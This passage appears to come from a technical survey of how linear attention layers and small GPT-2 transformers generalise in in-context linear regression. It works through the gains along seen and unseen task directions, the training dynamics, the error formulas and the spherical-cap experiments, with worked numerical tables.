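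Li and colleagues also trained linear attention layers in 20 dimensions, including some on tasks that varied much more in one direction than in the others. The test errors closely matched the theory. They reported the best of at least 20 runs and used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, so the match supports the formula for the end point of training but not for the path towards it. In their most uneven case, one direction had a training variance of 18.1 and the other 19 had 0.1 each. For noise-free prompts of 20 examples, the formula gives a gain of 0.90 in the first direction and 0.09 in each of the others, so a direction that the training tasks barely cover is already close to an unseen one.

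The expected gradient depends only on $\Sigma$, $n$ and $\sigma^2$, so three training tasks have the same average effect on this layer as infinitely many Gaussian tasks with the same second moments. This property of the gradient explains why the layer treats a finite set of tasks as a sample of a whole space.

For a small example, take the training tasks $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ in four dimensions, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. They are equally likely, each prompt has 20 examples, and the noise variance is 0.25. Each training task lies along its own direction and occurs a third of the time, so $s=1/3$ along $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and $s=0$ along $e_4$. The trace is 1, which gives $\nu=1.25/20=0.0625$. Along $e_1$, the gain is

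$$\frac{0.3333}{1.05\times 0.3333+0.0625}=\frac{0.3333}{0.4125}=0.81.$$

| Task | In training? | Training variance along it | Final gain | Rate of approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$, $e_2$ or $e_3$ | yes | 0.333 | 0.81 | 0.4125 |
| $(e_1+e_2+e_3)/\sqrt3$ | no | 0.333 | 0.81 | 0.4125 |
| $e_4$ | no | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The layer reproduces the unseen task $(e_1+e_2+e_3)/\sqrt3$ as accurately as the tasks it was trained on. Its estimates have no component along $e_4$, so its estimate for the task $e_1+e_4$ is $0.81\,e_1$.

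The last column follows from treating training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The gap between the gain and its final value shrinks exponentially at the rate $(1+1/n)s+\nu$.

### Why a gain along an unseen direction decays

Along $e_4$, every term with $\Sigma$ drops out of the gradient, which leaves

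$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\Gamma e_4=-\nu\,\Gamma e_4.$$

The vector $\Gamma e_4$ is the layer's response to one unit of $e_4$ in the rough estimate. Increasing this response doesn't help on any training task, and reducing it lowers the error caused by sampling. The fourth input coordinate is random and has no effect on the outputs in training. But with only 20 examples, it correlates with them by chance, so $c$ has a component along $e_4$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.0625}=0.25$. Passing that component on to the prediction would only add error.

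This decay is slow compared with learning. The gains along $e_1$ to $e_3$ start from zero and cover 99% of the distance to their final values by time 11.2, when an initial gain along $e_4$ would still be half its original size. Prompts of 200 examples would make the decay ten times slower.

With infinitely long prompts, $\nu$ is zero and the decay stops. The rough estimate is then exact and has no component along $e_4$ on any training prompt, so the training loss does not depend on $\Gamma e_4$ and the layer keeps its initial response to $e_4$. A layer that started with $\Gamma=I$ would solve $e_4$ perfectly after training. A layer that started with $\Gamma=0$ would still have no response to $e_4$, and this holds at any context length because a response of zero cannot decay further.

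Weight decay removes components of the initial weights that the loss does not affect. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves gradient flow exactly for a linear attention layer trained on a fixed, finite set of prompts, each from its own task. Certain combinations of the weights evolve independently, and each approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the curvature of the loss along that combination plus the strength of the weight decay. Where the curvature is zero, a combination keeps its starting value unless weight decay shrinks it to zero.

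In this finite setting, flat combinations are common even if the tasks cover every direction. With half as many prompts as weights, at least half of the curvatures are zero. Chance correlations between inputs and outputs also don't average out over a small set of prompts. The clean separation between seen and unseen directions therefore requires training on a steady supply of new prompts, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

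### When query, key and value have their own weights

An attention layer computes $\Gamma$ as a product of query and key matrices, which determine how strongly positions attend to one another, and value weights, which determine what they pass on. Training updates each of these factors rather than $\Gamma$ itself. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), earlier work by Zhang and colleagues showed that merging the query and key matrices can markedly change the path of learning. Merging may have less effect on the final solution. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), merged and separate matrices reached a similar solution when training prompts were plentiful, but the separate matrices had lower errors on new data when prompts were scarce.

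Kwon and colleagues work out the path for separate weights. Their prediction is

$$\hat y=v\,x_q^\top QK^\top c,$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are $d\times d$ matrices and the value weight $v$ is a single number. $Q$ and $K$ start as $\alpha I$, with $\alpha$ small, and $v$ starts at $\alpha\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the number of directions with nonzero training variance. Their Proposition 1 assumes standard normal inputs and training tasks that average to zero, and it takes the limit of infinite context. $Q$ and $K$ then remain diagonal in the principal directions of $\Sigma$ throughout training. Because they start out equal, they also share the same diagonal entries, here called $k_i$. The gain along direction $i$ is $g_i=v k_i^2$, and the entries follow the equations

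$$\tau\,\dot k_i=s_i\,(1-g_i)\,v k_i,\qquad \tau\,\dot v=\sum_i s_i\,(1-g_i)\,k_i^2.$$

The dot denotes the rate of change over training, and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate.

(The requirement that the tasks average to zero has to do with other weights in the layer. One group, which *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* keeps in its model, multiplies the query by the average squared output of the prompt. If these weights start at zero and the tasks average to zero, training leaves them there. The tasks $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ do not meet this condition, but adding their negatives to the training set would fix that without changing $\Sigma$.)

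The growth rate of $k_i$ is proportional to the training variance $s_i$. Along an unseen direction, $s_i=0$, so $k_i$ stays at $\alpha$. The gain still increases slightly, because it contains a factor $v$ that all directions share and that grows as the layer learns the training tasks.

Kwon and colleagues prove that $v^2$ equals the sum of $k_i^2$ over the $q$ seen directions throughout training. This conservation law determines how far the gain along an unseen direction rises. At the end of training, every seen direction has a gain of 1, so $k_i^2=1/v$. The law then becomes $v^2=q/v$, which gives $v=q^{1/3}$. The gain along an unseen direction therefore goes from $\alpha^3\sqrt q$ to $\alpha^2q^{1/3}$. With the values from Kwon and colleagues' simulation, $q=10$ and $\alpha=0.005$, it rises from about $4\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, a factor of about 136, but the layer still reproduces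 only 0.005% of the unseen component.

In terms of gradient influence, the shared weight $v$ adds a term that does not contain $c\cdot c'$:

$$(x_q^\top QK^\top c)\,(x_q'^\top QK^\top c').$$

Even orthogonal tasks influence each other through this term. But the term is proportional to the layer's current responses to both prompts, and the response to an unseen direction is tiny. A step on a training task can therefore amplify an existing response to an unseen direction but cannot create one.

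Separate weights also change how an unseen gain decays at finite context. With the sampling error $\nu$ added to the equations, an unseen gain $g$ shrinks at a rate of $2\nu v g^2$ once $v$ has settled. Because the rate depends on the square of the gain, the decay nearly stops when the gain is small. With 20 examples, a noise variance of 0.25 and the values of $q$ and $\alpha$ above, halving the unseen gain would take roughly 100,000 units of time (again steps multiplied by the learning rate), while learning the seen directions takes several hundred.

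### Shared directions first, then separate ones

The same equations predict the order in which the model learns the seen directions. Kwon and colleagues consider two equally common groups of Gaussian tasks. Each group varies only within its own subspace, and the two subspaces share some directions. A shared direction occurs in both groups, so it has twice the training variance of a direction that belongs to only one group.

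In practice, a twofold difference in variance leads to much more than a twofold difference in learning time, because $k_i$ grows in proportion to its own size. Early in training, the logarithm of $k_i$ rises twice as fast along shared directions as along separate ones, and all directions depend on the same slowly growing $v$. By the time the shared entries have grown from 0.005 to about 0.7, the separate ones are still below 0.1.

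The table lists the gains calculated from the equations above for Kwon and colleagues' simulated case, which has six shared directions, four separate directions and $\alpha=0.005$.

| Point in training | $v$ | Gain, shared directions | Gain, separate directions | Gain, unseen directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.016 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Shared gain reaches 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.014 | $4.4\times10^{-5}$ |
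| End | 2.15 | 1 | 1 | $5.4\times10^{-5}$ |

Once $v$ is large, the separate directions follow quickly. This second stage takes time that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, while the first takes time proportional to $1/\alpha$. Halving the initial weights therefore roughly doubles the length of the plateau at the start of training, when the loss hardly falls. A layer that trained $\Gamma$ directly from zero would have no such plateau, because its gains would start rising immediately.

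Overlap between the groups also shortens the plateau. Kwon and colleagues compare the two groups with a single Gaussian that spreads the same total variance evenly over the same $q$ directions. If a fraction $\kappa$ of these directions is shared, the growth phase takes

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt\kappa}$$

times as long as with the single Gaussian. For six shared directions out of ten, this is a saving of 10%. The largest possible saving is 17%, when about 17% of the directions are shared, and without any overlap there is none. The derivation relies on approximations for how the separate directions grow, though simulations of the full equations agree well with the predicted times.

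The order of learning also appeared in trained models. Kwon and colleagues trained a linear attention layer in 15 dimensions, with four shared and eight separate directions. Its test loss fell first on tasks along the shared directions and then on tasks along the separate ones. They also trained a 6-layer GPT-2 model on an equal mixture of ordinary linear regression in ten dimensions and a sparse version in which five components of the task were always zero. The other five occur in both kinds of task, so they have twice as much training variance as the five that are sometimes zero. The loss fell first on the sparse tasks and soon after on the ordinary ones.

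The GPT-2 result supports the predicted order of learning in a full transformer. It does not test the prediction for unseen directions, because the training mixture covers all ten directions.

### What depends on the simplified model

The influence formula holds for any network trained by small gradient steps, but the factor $c\cdot c'$ is specific to linear attention. In a full transformer, the inner product of two gradients can depend on many features of the prompts and can change during training. Two tasks with a large overlap might then come to have little influence on each other, which would let the network memorise them separately. Orthogonal tasks might also affect each other through layers that process all prompts alike.

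A single softmax layer may stay close to the linear case if prompts are long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares softmax attention on finite prompts with linear attention on infinite prompts, both under gradient flow. How several layers behave together remains an open question, and the threshold experiments in the previous section used between two and twelve layers.

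All the calculations above assume that the input coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Suppose instead that the first and fourth coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The rough estimate $c$ then averages $(1,0,0,0.5)$ for the task $e_1$ and $(0.5,0,0,1)$ for $e_4$, instead of $w$. The product $c\cdot c'$ for these two tasks is 1 on average, although the tasks are orthogonal.

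Training on $e_1$ therefore changes the predictions on $e_4$, but the layer does not learn $e_4$. Li and colleagues' formula, which covers correlated inputs, gives an estimate of about $0.5\,e_1$ when the true task is $e_4$, the prompt is long, and the training variance along $e_4$ is negligible. This is the best estimate that uses only the first coordinate. It lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.75, not counting noise, but the fourth coordinate still has no effect on the prediction.

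How strongly the trained layer responds to an unseen direction depends on its starting weights. Kwon and colleagues find almost no gain in unseen directions, but this requires a small $\alpha$. With $q=10$, the final unseen gain of $\alpha^2q^{1/3}$ would be 0.02 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.54 for $\alpha=0.5$. They also start from multiples of the identity matrix, which keeps the directions from mixing. Random starting matrices, which are usual in practice, would mix them, so a component along one direction could produce an output along another.

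Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, start from a linear attention model that solves any linear task from examples, so its weights already respond to every task direction. They then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on the narrower goal of predicting the outputs of one task, $w_0$, without any examples in the prompt. To measure the side effects, they test it on the opposite task, $-w_0$, with unlimited examples. If fine-tuning changes all the attention weights, the error on $-w_0$ rises to that of a model that always predicts zero. If it changes only the value weights, the increase is $1/(d+4)^2$ times as large, where $d$ is the task dimension, or about 0.2% as large when $d = 20$. Adding a loss on prompts with examples from $w_0$ restores the few-shot error on $w_0$ to the noise level but makes the increase on $-w_0$ four times as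 large.

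## Predicting the error on unseen tasks from the span and spread of training tasks

After training, the weights of a linear attention layer no longer change, and the gains from the previous section determine its expected error on any new task. Kwon and colleagues derive a formula for this error in their 2025 paper. For standard normal inputs and a test prompt with $m$ examples, the expected squared error on a task $w$ is

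$$E(w)=\sigma^2+\sum_i(1-g_i)^2w_i^2+\frac1m\Big[\sum_i g_i^2w_i^2+\big(\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2\big)\sum_i g_i^2\Big].$$

Here $w_i$ is the task's component along the $i$-th principal direction of the training tasks, and $g_i$ is the gain along it. The first term is the noise in the query's own output, which no predictor can avoid. The second is the part of the task the layer fails to reproduce. The third is the sampling error the layer passes on, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Every direction with a nonzero gain adds to this term, even if the task has no component along it.

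The training tasks enter the formula only through the gains. The span of the training tasks determines which parts of a new task the layer can reproduce, and their spread within that span determines how well it reproduces them from a limited number of examples.

### Tasks between and beyond the training subspaces

To test the role of the span, Kwon and colleagues draw half of the training tasks from one $r$-dimensional subspace and half from a second, orthogonal one. They draw the test tasks from a third subspace, made by rotating the first towards the second by an angle $\theta$. With $r=1$, the training tasks lie on the horizontal or vertical axis of a plane, and the test tasks lie on a slanted line. At any angle strictly between 0° and 90°, there is zero probability of drawing a training task from the test subspace.

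Kwon and colleagues prove that the error nevertheless falls to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ at every angle as the prompts become infinitely long. The same holds for tasks between any number $K$ of equally common orthogonal subspaces. The 2025 paper also bounds the number of examples needed. If training and test prompts both contain $n$ examples, the error formula gives the exact excess over the noise:

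$$\frac{r\,c}{n+c},\qquad c=K(r+\sigma^2)+1.$$

The angle does not appear in it, because the gain is the same in all $Kr$ training directions.

Outside the span the angle matters. If the test subspace tilts away from the whole $q$-dimensional training span by an angle $\theta$, the error with infinitely long prompts is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

At 90° the layer does no better than a predictor that always answers zero.

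In the 2025 paper, Kwon and colleagues compare training on a union of two subspaces with training on a single Gaussian that covers only the first subspace. The table gives the errors calculated from the formula for $r=5$, prompts of 150 examples and no noise. Always answering zero would give an error of 5.

| Angle of test tasks from the first subspace | Trained on the first subspace only | Trained on both subspaces |
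|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 30° | 1.43 | 0.34 |
| 45° | 2.67 | 0.34 |
| 90° | 5.15 | 0.34 |

The union in this comparison has two groups of tasks and twice as many directions, and the extra directions account for the difference. The layer's final weights depend only on the second moments of the training tasks, so a single Gaussian spread evenly over all ten directions would produce the same layer as the union. Compared with a Gaussian of the same span, separate groups only speed up training, as the previous section described.

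### What "out of distribution" means here

Kwon and colleagues suggest that in many reported successes on out-of-distribution tasks, the test tasks were absent from training but lay in the span of the training tasks. They repeated one such test from earlier work, in which the training tasks had equal variance in all five directions and the test tasks had a different variance in some of them. As expected, the error approached zero with long prompts.

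If a transformer can succeed only on tasks in the span of its training tasks, "out of distribution" covers two very different cases. A task within the span can be easy even where the training distribution has no density, because a linear layer's response to a sum of tasks is, on average, the sum of its responses to each. A task along an unseen direction can't be built from the training tasks, so the layer has no responses to add up.

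The boundary of the span is also less sharp in practice than in the theorems. In the proofs, every direction has a small training variance $\epsilon$, which goes to zero before the prompts become long. If $\epsilon$ stayed fixed, sufficiently long prompts would bring the gain close to 1 in every direction. With $r=5$, no noise and the value $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ from Kwon and colleagues' simulations, the gain along a direction with only this variance is 0.0003 for training prompts of 150 examples. Reaching one half would take about 500,000 examples per prompt. A direction therefore counts as unseen in practice if its training variance is small compared with the sampling error.

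Fine-tuning can add missing directions. Kwon and colleagues prove that for a layer trained on one $r$-dimensional subspace, a rank-$r$ update is enough to cover a second such subspace as well. Gradient descent found such an update in their simulations.

### Tests with GPT-2 and nonlinear functions

Kwon and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 6 layers and a width of 128 on tasks from two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, without noise. With long prompts, its error was close to zero at every angle between the subspaces. For tasks outside the subspaces' span, the error approached the value predicted for linear attention.

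Both results are more informative than the theorem alone, because a full transformer could have learned other methods. On the training prompts, it could have identified which of the two subspaces the task came from and searched only there. Six noise-free examples are enough for that, whereas ten are necessary if the task may lie anywhere in the span. There would be no particular reason to expect such a model to solve tasks between the subspaces, but GPT-2 solved them. GPT-2 could also have learned ordinary least squares, which recovers any task in 20 dimensions from 20 examples. The prompts had 150, so least squares would have succeeded outside the span too, but GPT-2 failed there.

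Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but they tested only one small model with one training setup, which is too little evidence for such a general claim. They also drew new tasks throughout, so the model had no fixed list to memorise.

The span also matters for some nonlinear functions. In another experiment, each training prompt used a random multiple of one of three functions, $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$ or $\cos(3\pi x)$, never a mixture. The trained GPT-2 model still had a low error on mixtures of all three. A model trained only on multiples of $\cos(\pi x)$ got worse as the test function moved away from that curve. Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to normally distributed inputs, gave the same pattern. These functions are nonlinear in $x$, but a mixture is a weighted sum of them, so they correspond to the directions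 in linear regression.

### Random tasks in high dimensions

Kwon and colleagues choose the training directions by hand, whereas *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* draws $M$ Gaussian tasks at random and lets the dimension $d$ go to infinity. The context length grows with $d$ because each prompt has to determine the $d$ components of its task. The number of tasks also grows with $d$ because enough tasks are needed to learn how the task distribution varies in $d$ directions. The number of training prompts grows with $d^2$ because the model has to learn the $d^2$ entries of $\Gamma$.

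As described earlier, the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks approaches $C(1-M/d)$ for $M<d$ and zero for $M>d$. This is because $M<d$ random training tasks span only an $M$-dimensional subspace, so on average a fraction $1-M/d$ of a new task's squared length lies outside it. If the outputs have no noise and unit variance, $C$ is 1 and the limiting gap equals this fraction. The paper describes the transition as one from memorising to generalising. For this layer, it happens when the training tasks span the whole task space.

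Noise makes $C$ larger, sometimes much larger. Suppose $M<d$ and the number of training prompts is fixed at some multiple of $d^2$, with at least $Md$ prompts in total. Then the error on new tasks eventually grows without limit as training and test prompts get longer. During training, the rough estimate of the task contains only chance fluctuations in an unseen direction. Longer prompts shrink these fluctuations, so a layer needs larger weights to fit output noise with them. When a new task has a real component in that direction, these weights amplify it greatly. Penalising large weights prevents this, as does a steady supply of new prompts.

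Too little data causes a related problem even when the tasks cover every direction. If training fits its prompts without a penalty on the weights, the error peaks where the number of prompts equals the number of weights. Beyond the peak, with many tasks and long prompts, it is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\tau}{\tau-1},\qquad \tau=\frac{\text{number of training prompts}}{d^2}.$$

This is eleven times the noise variance at $\tau=1.1$ but only twice at $\tau=2$. The same peak appeared in trained transformers. Across four architectures, including two with several softmax layers, its position grew as the dimension raised to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. According to the paper, this peak should not appear in models that see each training example only once, as large language models mostly do.

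### When training and test tasks spread differently

Even if the training tasks cover every direction, they may vary most in directions that matter little at test time. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate the error for any combination of training and test spread. They use the same high-dimensional limit but draw the $M$ training tasks from a Gaussian with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ and the test tasks from one with covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. The error is then

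$$e_{\text{scalar}}+\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\big).$$

The first term depends on the test tasks only through their average size. The second is the alignment measure, and a high value means poor alignment. The matrix $\mathcal K$ has the same principal directions as $C_{\text{train}}$ but ranks them in the opposite order, so directions with a large training variance have small entries. (Letey and colleagues prove the ordering for more than $d^2$ training prompts and checked it numerically for fewer.)

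With unlimited training prompts, $\mathcal K$ is the average of $(I-\Gamma)^2$ over random draws of the $M$ training tasks, so the alignment term is the share of the test tasks that the layer fails to reproduce. The exact formula for $\mathcal K$ also accounts for a limited number of prompts. Simpler measures such as $\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$ leave out the number of tasks, the context length and the noise, all of which limit how much of $C_{\text{train}}$ the layer can learn.

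Letey and colleagues checked the measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention in 20 dimensions. They kept the training covariance fixed and varied the test covariance, though all the test covariances shared their principal directions with the training covariance. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test error, compared with 0.98 for a simplified version and 0.96 for $\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$. The experiment shows that alignment predicts which test distributions are harder for a small transformer, but not that the transformer's errors match the formula. It also gives little evidence that the new measure predicts better than the simpler ones.

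### Why more training tasks can hurt

In Letey and colleagues' calculations for linear attention, adding training tasks can reduce the error on some test tasks and increase it on others. One of their examples has 120 dimensions, 240 examples per prompt and a training variance that falls steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. With unlimited training prompts, the error on tasks along the strongest direction falls from about 1.0 with very few training tasks to about 0.25 with very many. On tasks along the weakest direction, it rises from about 1.0 to 1.15, which is worse than always answering zero. The extra tasks hardly increase the gain along the weakest direction, but they increase the gains along other directions, and each of those increases adds sampling error.

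The same trade-off appears in a two-dimensional example. Every training task is either $e_1=(1,0)$ or $e_2=(0,1)$, each prompt has 10 examples, and the noise variance is 0.25. If all the training tasks are $e_1$, the gain is 0.82 along $e_1$ and 0 along $e_2$. If half are $e_2$, both gains are 0.74. The table shows the errors, excluding noise in the query's output.

| Share of $e_2$ in training | Gains along $e_1$, $e_2$ | Error on $e_1$ | Error on $e_2$ | Average error if 10% of test tasks are $e_2$ |
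|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82, 0 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.81, 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Going from no $e_2$ tasks to an equal mixture raises the error on $e_1$ by 0.076 and lowers the error on $e_2$ by 0.82. A little under half of the increase on $e_1$ comes from the lower gain along $e_1$, and the rest is additional sampling error, mostly through the second direction. If fewer than about 8% of the test tasks are $e_2$, the layer trained on $e_1$ alone has a lower average error than the one trained on the equal mixture. The increase on $e_1$ shrinks with longer prompts, to 0.006 with 200 examples.

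In the last column, the layer whose training mixture matches the test mixture has the lowest error. Matching is always best with unlimited tasks and prompts, because training then minimises the same error that the test measures. Letey and colleagues show that a mismatch can be better when the number of training tasks is small. They let the variance of the $j$-th direction fall as $j^{-p}$ and fixed $p=0.9$ for the test tasks. With few training tasks, a somewhat larger $p$ in training gave a lower test error than the matching value. A small sample of tasks cannot cover many directions well, so concentrating it on the most important ones helps. Too large a $p$ left out directions needed for the test tasks, and the advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew.

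### Tasks that share a low-dimensional structure

Real tasks often have structure in common. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, model this by drawing all $M$ training tasks from one $r$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional task space. The number of tasks required then depends on $r$ instead of $d$. Let $b=\min(r,M)$ be the number of directions that the training tasks cover. With very long training prompts, a plentiful supply of them, no noise and outputs of unit variance, their results for a test prompt of $m$ examples reduce to

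$$\begin{aligned}
\text{training task:}&\quad \frac bm,\\
\text{new task from the same subspace:}&\quad \frac bm+1-\frac br,\\
\text{new task from the whole space:}&\quad \frac bm+1-\frac bd.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the sampling error, and the rest is the fraction of the task outside the directions covered in training. With at least $r$ training tasks, new tasks from the same subspace are as easy as the training tasks. The table shows this for $d=40$, $M=20$ and $m=160$.

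| Dimension $r$ of the shared subspace | Training task | New task, same subspace | New task, whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Lowering $r$ from 40 to 20 lets the model handle new tasks from the shared subspace without raising its error on tasks from the whole space. Lowering it further to 10 halves the error on tasks within the subspace but raises the error on tasks outside it. Takanami and colleagues therefore see the best compromise near $r=M$, where there are just enough training tasks to span their subspace.

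Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics with a non-rigorous step, but its predictions closely match simulations. In a single softmax layer, the errors on training tasks and on new tasks from the same subspace also fell as $r$ decreased. But there was no sharp transition, and on tasks from the whole space the layer did worse than always answering zero. Takanami and colleagues did not test softmax attention with very long prompts, where they expect the transition to be clearest.

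They also confirm in simulations that training on finite prompts helps a layer ignore unseen directions, as the previous section derived. They trained one set of layers on the exact task vectors, as if the prompts were infinitely long, and another on ordinary prompts, starting both from random weights. When the tasks did not span the whole space, the layers trained on exact vectors did worse on new tasks from the same subspace. Training had not removed their random initial response to unseen directions, so at test time the sampling error in those directions carried through to their predictions.

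### Why linear attention cannot return to memorising

All these formulas describe a layer that cannot express the memorising solution. When the outputs are noisy, its loss also has a single minimum, so longer training does not lead it to a different solution.

A model of this kind can fail on an unseen task because the task lies outside the span of the training tasks or because the training tasks varied too little along its direction. It cannot first learn a general rule and later switch to memorizing the training tasks.

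Full transformers can also fail by memorising their training tasks, and the span of those tasks then predicts the error poorly. Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on 64 tasks in 8 dimensions. These tasks span the whole space with probability one, but the transformer still followed the memorising solution.

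## Training on one region of the task space

A transformer can fail to learn a general rule even when it has no fixed list of tasks to memorise. In their main experiment, Goddard and colleagues drew a new task for every training prompt, but only from one region of the task space. The region was a cap on the unit sphere in 10 dimensions, consisting of all unit vectors within an angle $\varphi$ of a fixed vector $v$, the pole. The cap is a half-sphere at $\varphi=90°$ and the whole sphere at 180°.

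A separate GPT-2-style transformer, with 10 layers and a width of 128, was trained for each of twelve half-angles from 15° to 180°. Each prompt had 50 examples, and training took 58,000 steps of 128 prompts, or about 7.4 million prompts. The test tasks came from bands 5° wide at increasing distances from the pole, and the last band reached the opposite pole, $-v$.

Without noise, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks from inside their cap. Models trained on wider caps had a low and nearly equal error in every band. A model trained on a 120° cap could therefore solve tasks up to 60° beyond the cap's edge. Even below this transition, models trained on caps of about 45° or wider did better at the opposite pole than they would have by using the closest task in their cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

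To locate the transition, Goddard and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the error across test angles by its mean. This ratio drops sharply once a model's error is similar in all directions. A second run with new initial weights and new tasks gave consistent results. But the half-angles were 15° apart, so 120° is only a rough estimate of where the transition occurs.

The share of the sphere that the training tasks cover is unlikely to determine by itself where the transition occurs. Angles can be misleading about this share in ten dimensions, where most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A 120° cap contains 94% of the sphere, and a 45° cap contains less than 1%. In three dimensions, a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere, but the transition still came at around 120°. It also stayed there when Goddard and colleagues trained models with two, three and ten layers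 on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks.

### Why the best predictor for the cap fails outside it

If tasks can come only from the cap, the best estimate is an average over all tasks in the cap, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w=\frac{\int_{\text{cap}} w\;p(\text{examples}\mid w)\,dw}{\int_{\text{cap}} p(\text{examples}\mid w)\,dw}.$$

This is the memorising solution with a continuous region in place of a list. An average of vectors from the cap can lie below the surface of the sphere, but it cannot cross the flat plane through the cap's rim. Its component along $v$ is therefore at least $\cos\varphi$. The task $-v$ has a component of $-1$, so the squared error on it is at least

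$$(1+\cos\varphi)^2,$$

which is 3.9 for a 15° cap, 1 for a half-sphere and 0.25 for a 120° cap. Additional examples cannot push the error below this bound.

Goddard and colleagues state the limit slightly differently, taking the best estimate to be the task in the cap closest to the target. This gives an error of $2+2\cos\varphi$ at the opposite pole, or 1 for a 120° cap, but it overlooks averaging, which can bring the estimate closer. For a 45° cap, the error is 3.4 without averaging and 2.9 with it, so averaging alone could account for a small part of the partial success below the transition. It could not account for full success at 120°, because the models they count as successful have an error below 0.04 there.

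The transformers thus generalise because they miss the optimum for their training distribution, though their error on that distribution is only slightly higher as a result. Without noise, ten examples determine a ten-dimensional task exactly, so with ten or more examples ordinary least squares is as accurate as the best predictor for the cap. Restricting the estimate to the cap helps only with fewer examples, and the benefit shrinks quickly as the cap widens. Before the first example, the best guess is the average task in the cap. For a 15° cap, this guess lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.055, but for a 120° cap it lowers it by only 0.0014. When the outputs are noisy, the restriction also helps on longer prompts, which may be why the transition then requires a wider cap.

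The errors on short prompts fit this account. On tasks from their own cap, models trained on caps of up to about 90° made smaller errors than least squares when there were few examples. The model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares on long prompts, so its specialised rule increased its error once the examples alone were enough to determine the task. Models above the transition performed much like least squares at every context length, but they still made a small error after ten examples, when least squares makes none.

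Goddard and colleagues also trained models on task vectors of length one and tested them on vectors from the same cap scaled to other lengths. Models trained on caps of about 45° or more also solved shorter tasks. The best predictor for the cap could not have done this in general, because with a 45° cap its estimates have a component of at least 0.71 along $v$, while a task of length 0.5 has a component of at most 0.5. These models did not rely on the fixed length of their training tasks, though those trained on caps narrower than about 120° still failed on distant parts of the sphere.

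Training on narrow caps also went through two stages. For a 45° cap, Goddard and colleagues trained a second transformer on only the component of the inputs along $v$. Early in training, the ordinary model's loss followed the second one's, so it was probably using only this component too. It learned to use the other directions later. Linear attention would learn in the same order, because the training variance along the axis of a 45° cap is about 13 times that in each of the other directions.

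### Combining the width of the cap with the number of tasks

In the main experiment, every prompt had a new task. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on fixed sets of tasks to see how the width of the cap interacts with the number of tasks. They trained four models for each combination of the twelve half-angles and ten set sizes, which ranged from 4 to 2,048 tasks.

They tested each model on new tasks within 5° of the pole and on tasks near the opposite pole. They divided the error near the pole by the largest error possible within the cap, because even an arbitrary guess from a narrow cap is always close to the target. They divided the error near the opposite pole by 4, the largest squared error possible on the unit sphere. A model passed a test if the result was below 0.01.

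| Training tasks | New tasks in the cap | Tasks at the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Few | fails | fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | passes | fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | passes | passes |

Goddard and colleagues call the first regime in-weights learning, because the model has stored its training tasks in its weights and cannot infer a new task from the examples. The boundary of the last regime runs diagonally across the diagram, which suggests that a wider cap can partly make up for having fewer tasks, and more tasks for a narrower cap. But when there are few tasks, widening the cap can also hurt performance, even on new tasks from the cap, probably because the same number of tasks is spread over a larger region.

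They also repeated Raventós and colleagues' test on paths between two training tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks did about as well as the memorising solution, and those trained on enough tasks did better than it at every cap width.

The number of tasks at which the boundary falls is probably specific to this setup. Goddard and colleagues' models could generalise from 2,048 tasks or fewer, whereas the main model of Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,384. But that model trained on many more prompts, which favours memorising when the number of tasks is below its threshold. Goddard and colleagues report that all their models had converged, but they did not test whether much longer training would shift the boundary.

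### Other kinds of task

Similar transitions appeared when the rule was not linear, and when Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs to a cap instead of the tasks.

| Rule | What came from a cap | Approximate transition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no noise | task vector | 120° |
| Linear, noise variance 0.25 | task vector | 135° |
| Linear | inputs | 105°, less clear |
| Yes-or-no label: is $w\cdot x$ positive? | task vector | 135° |
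| Small neural network | all 12 weights together | 60° |
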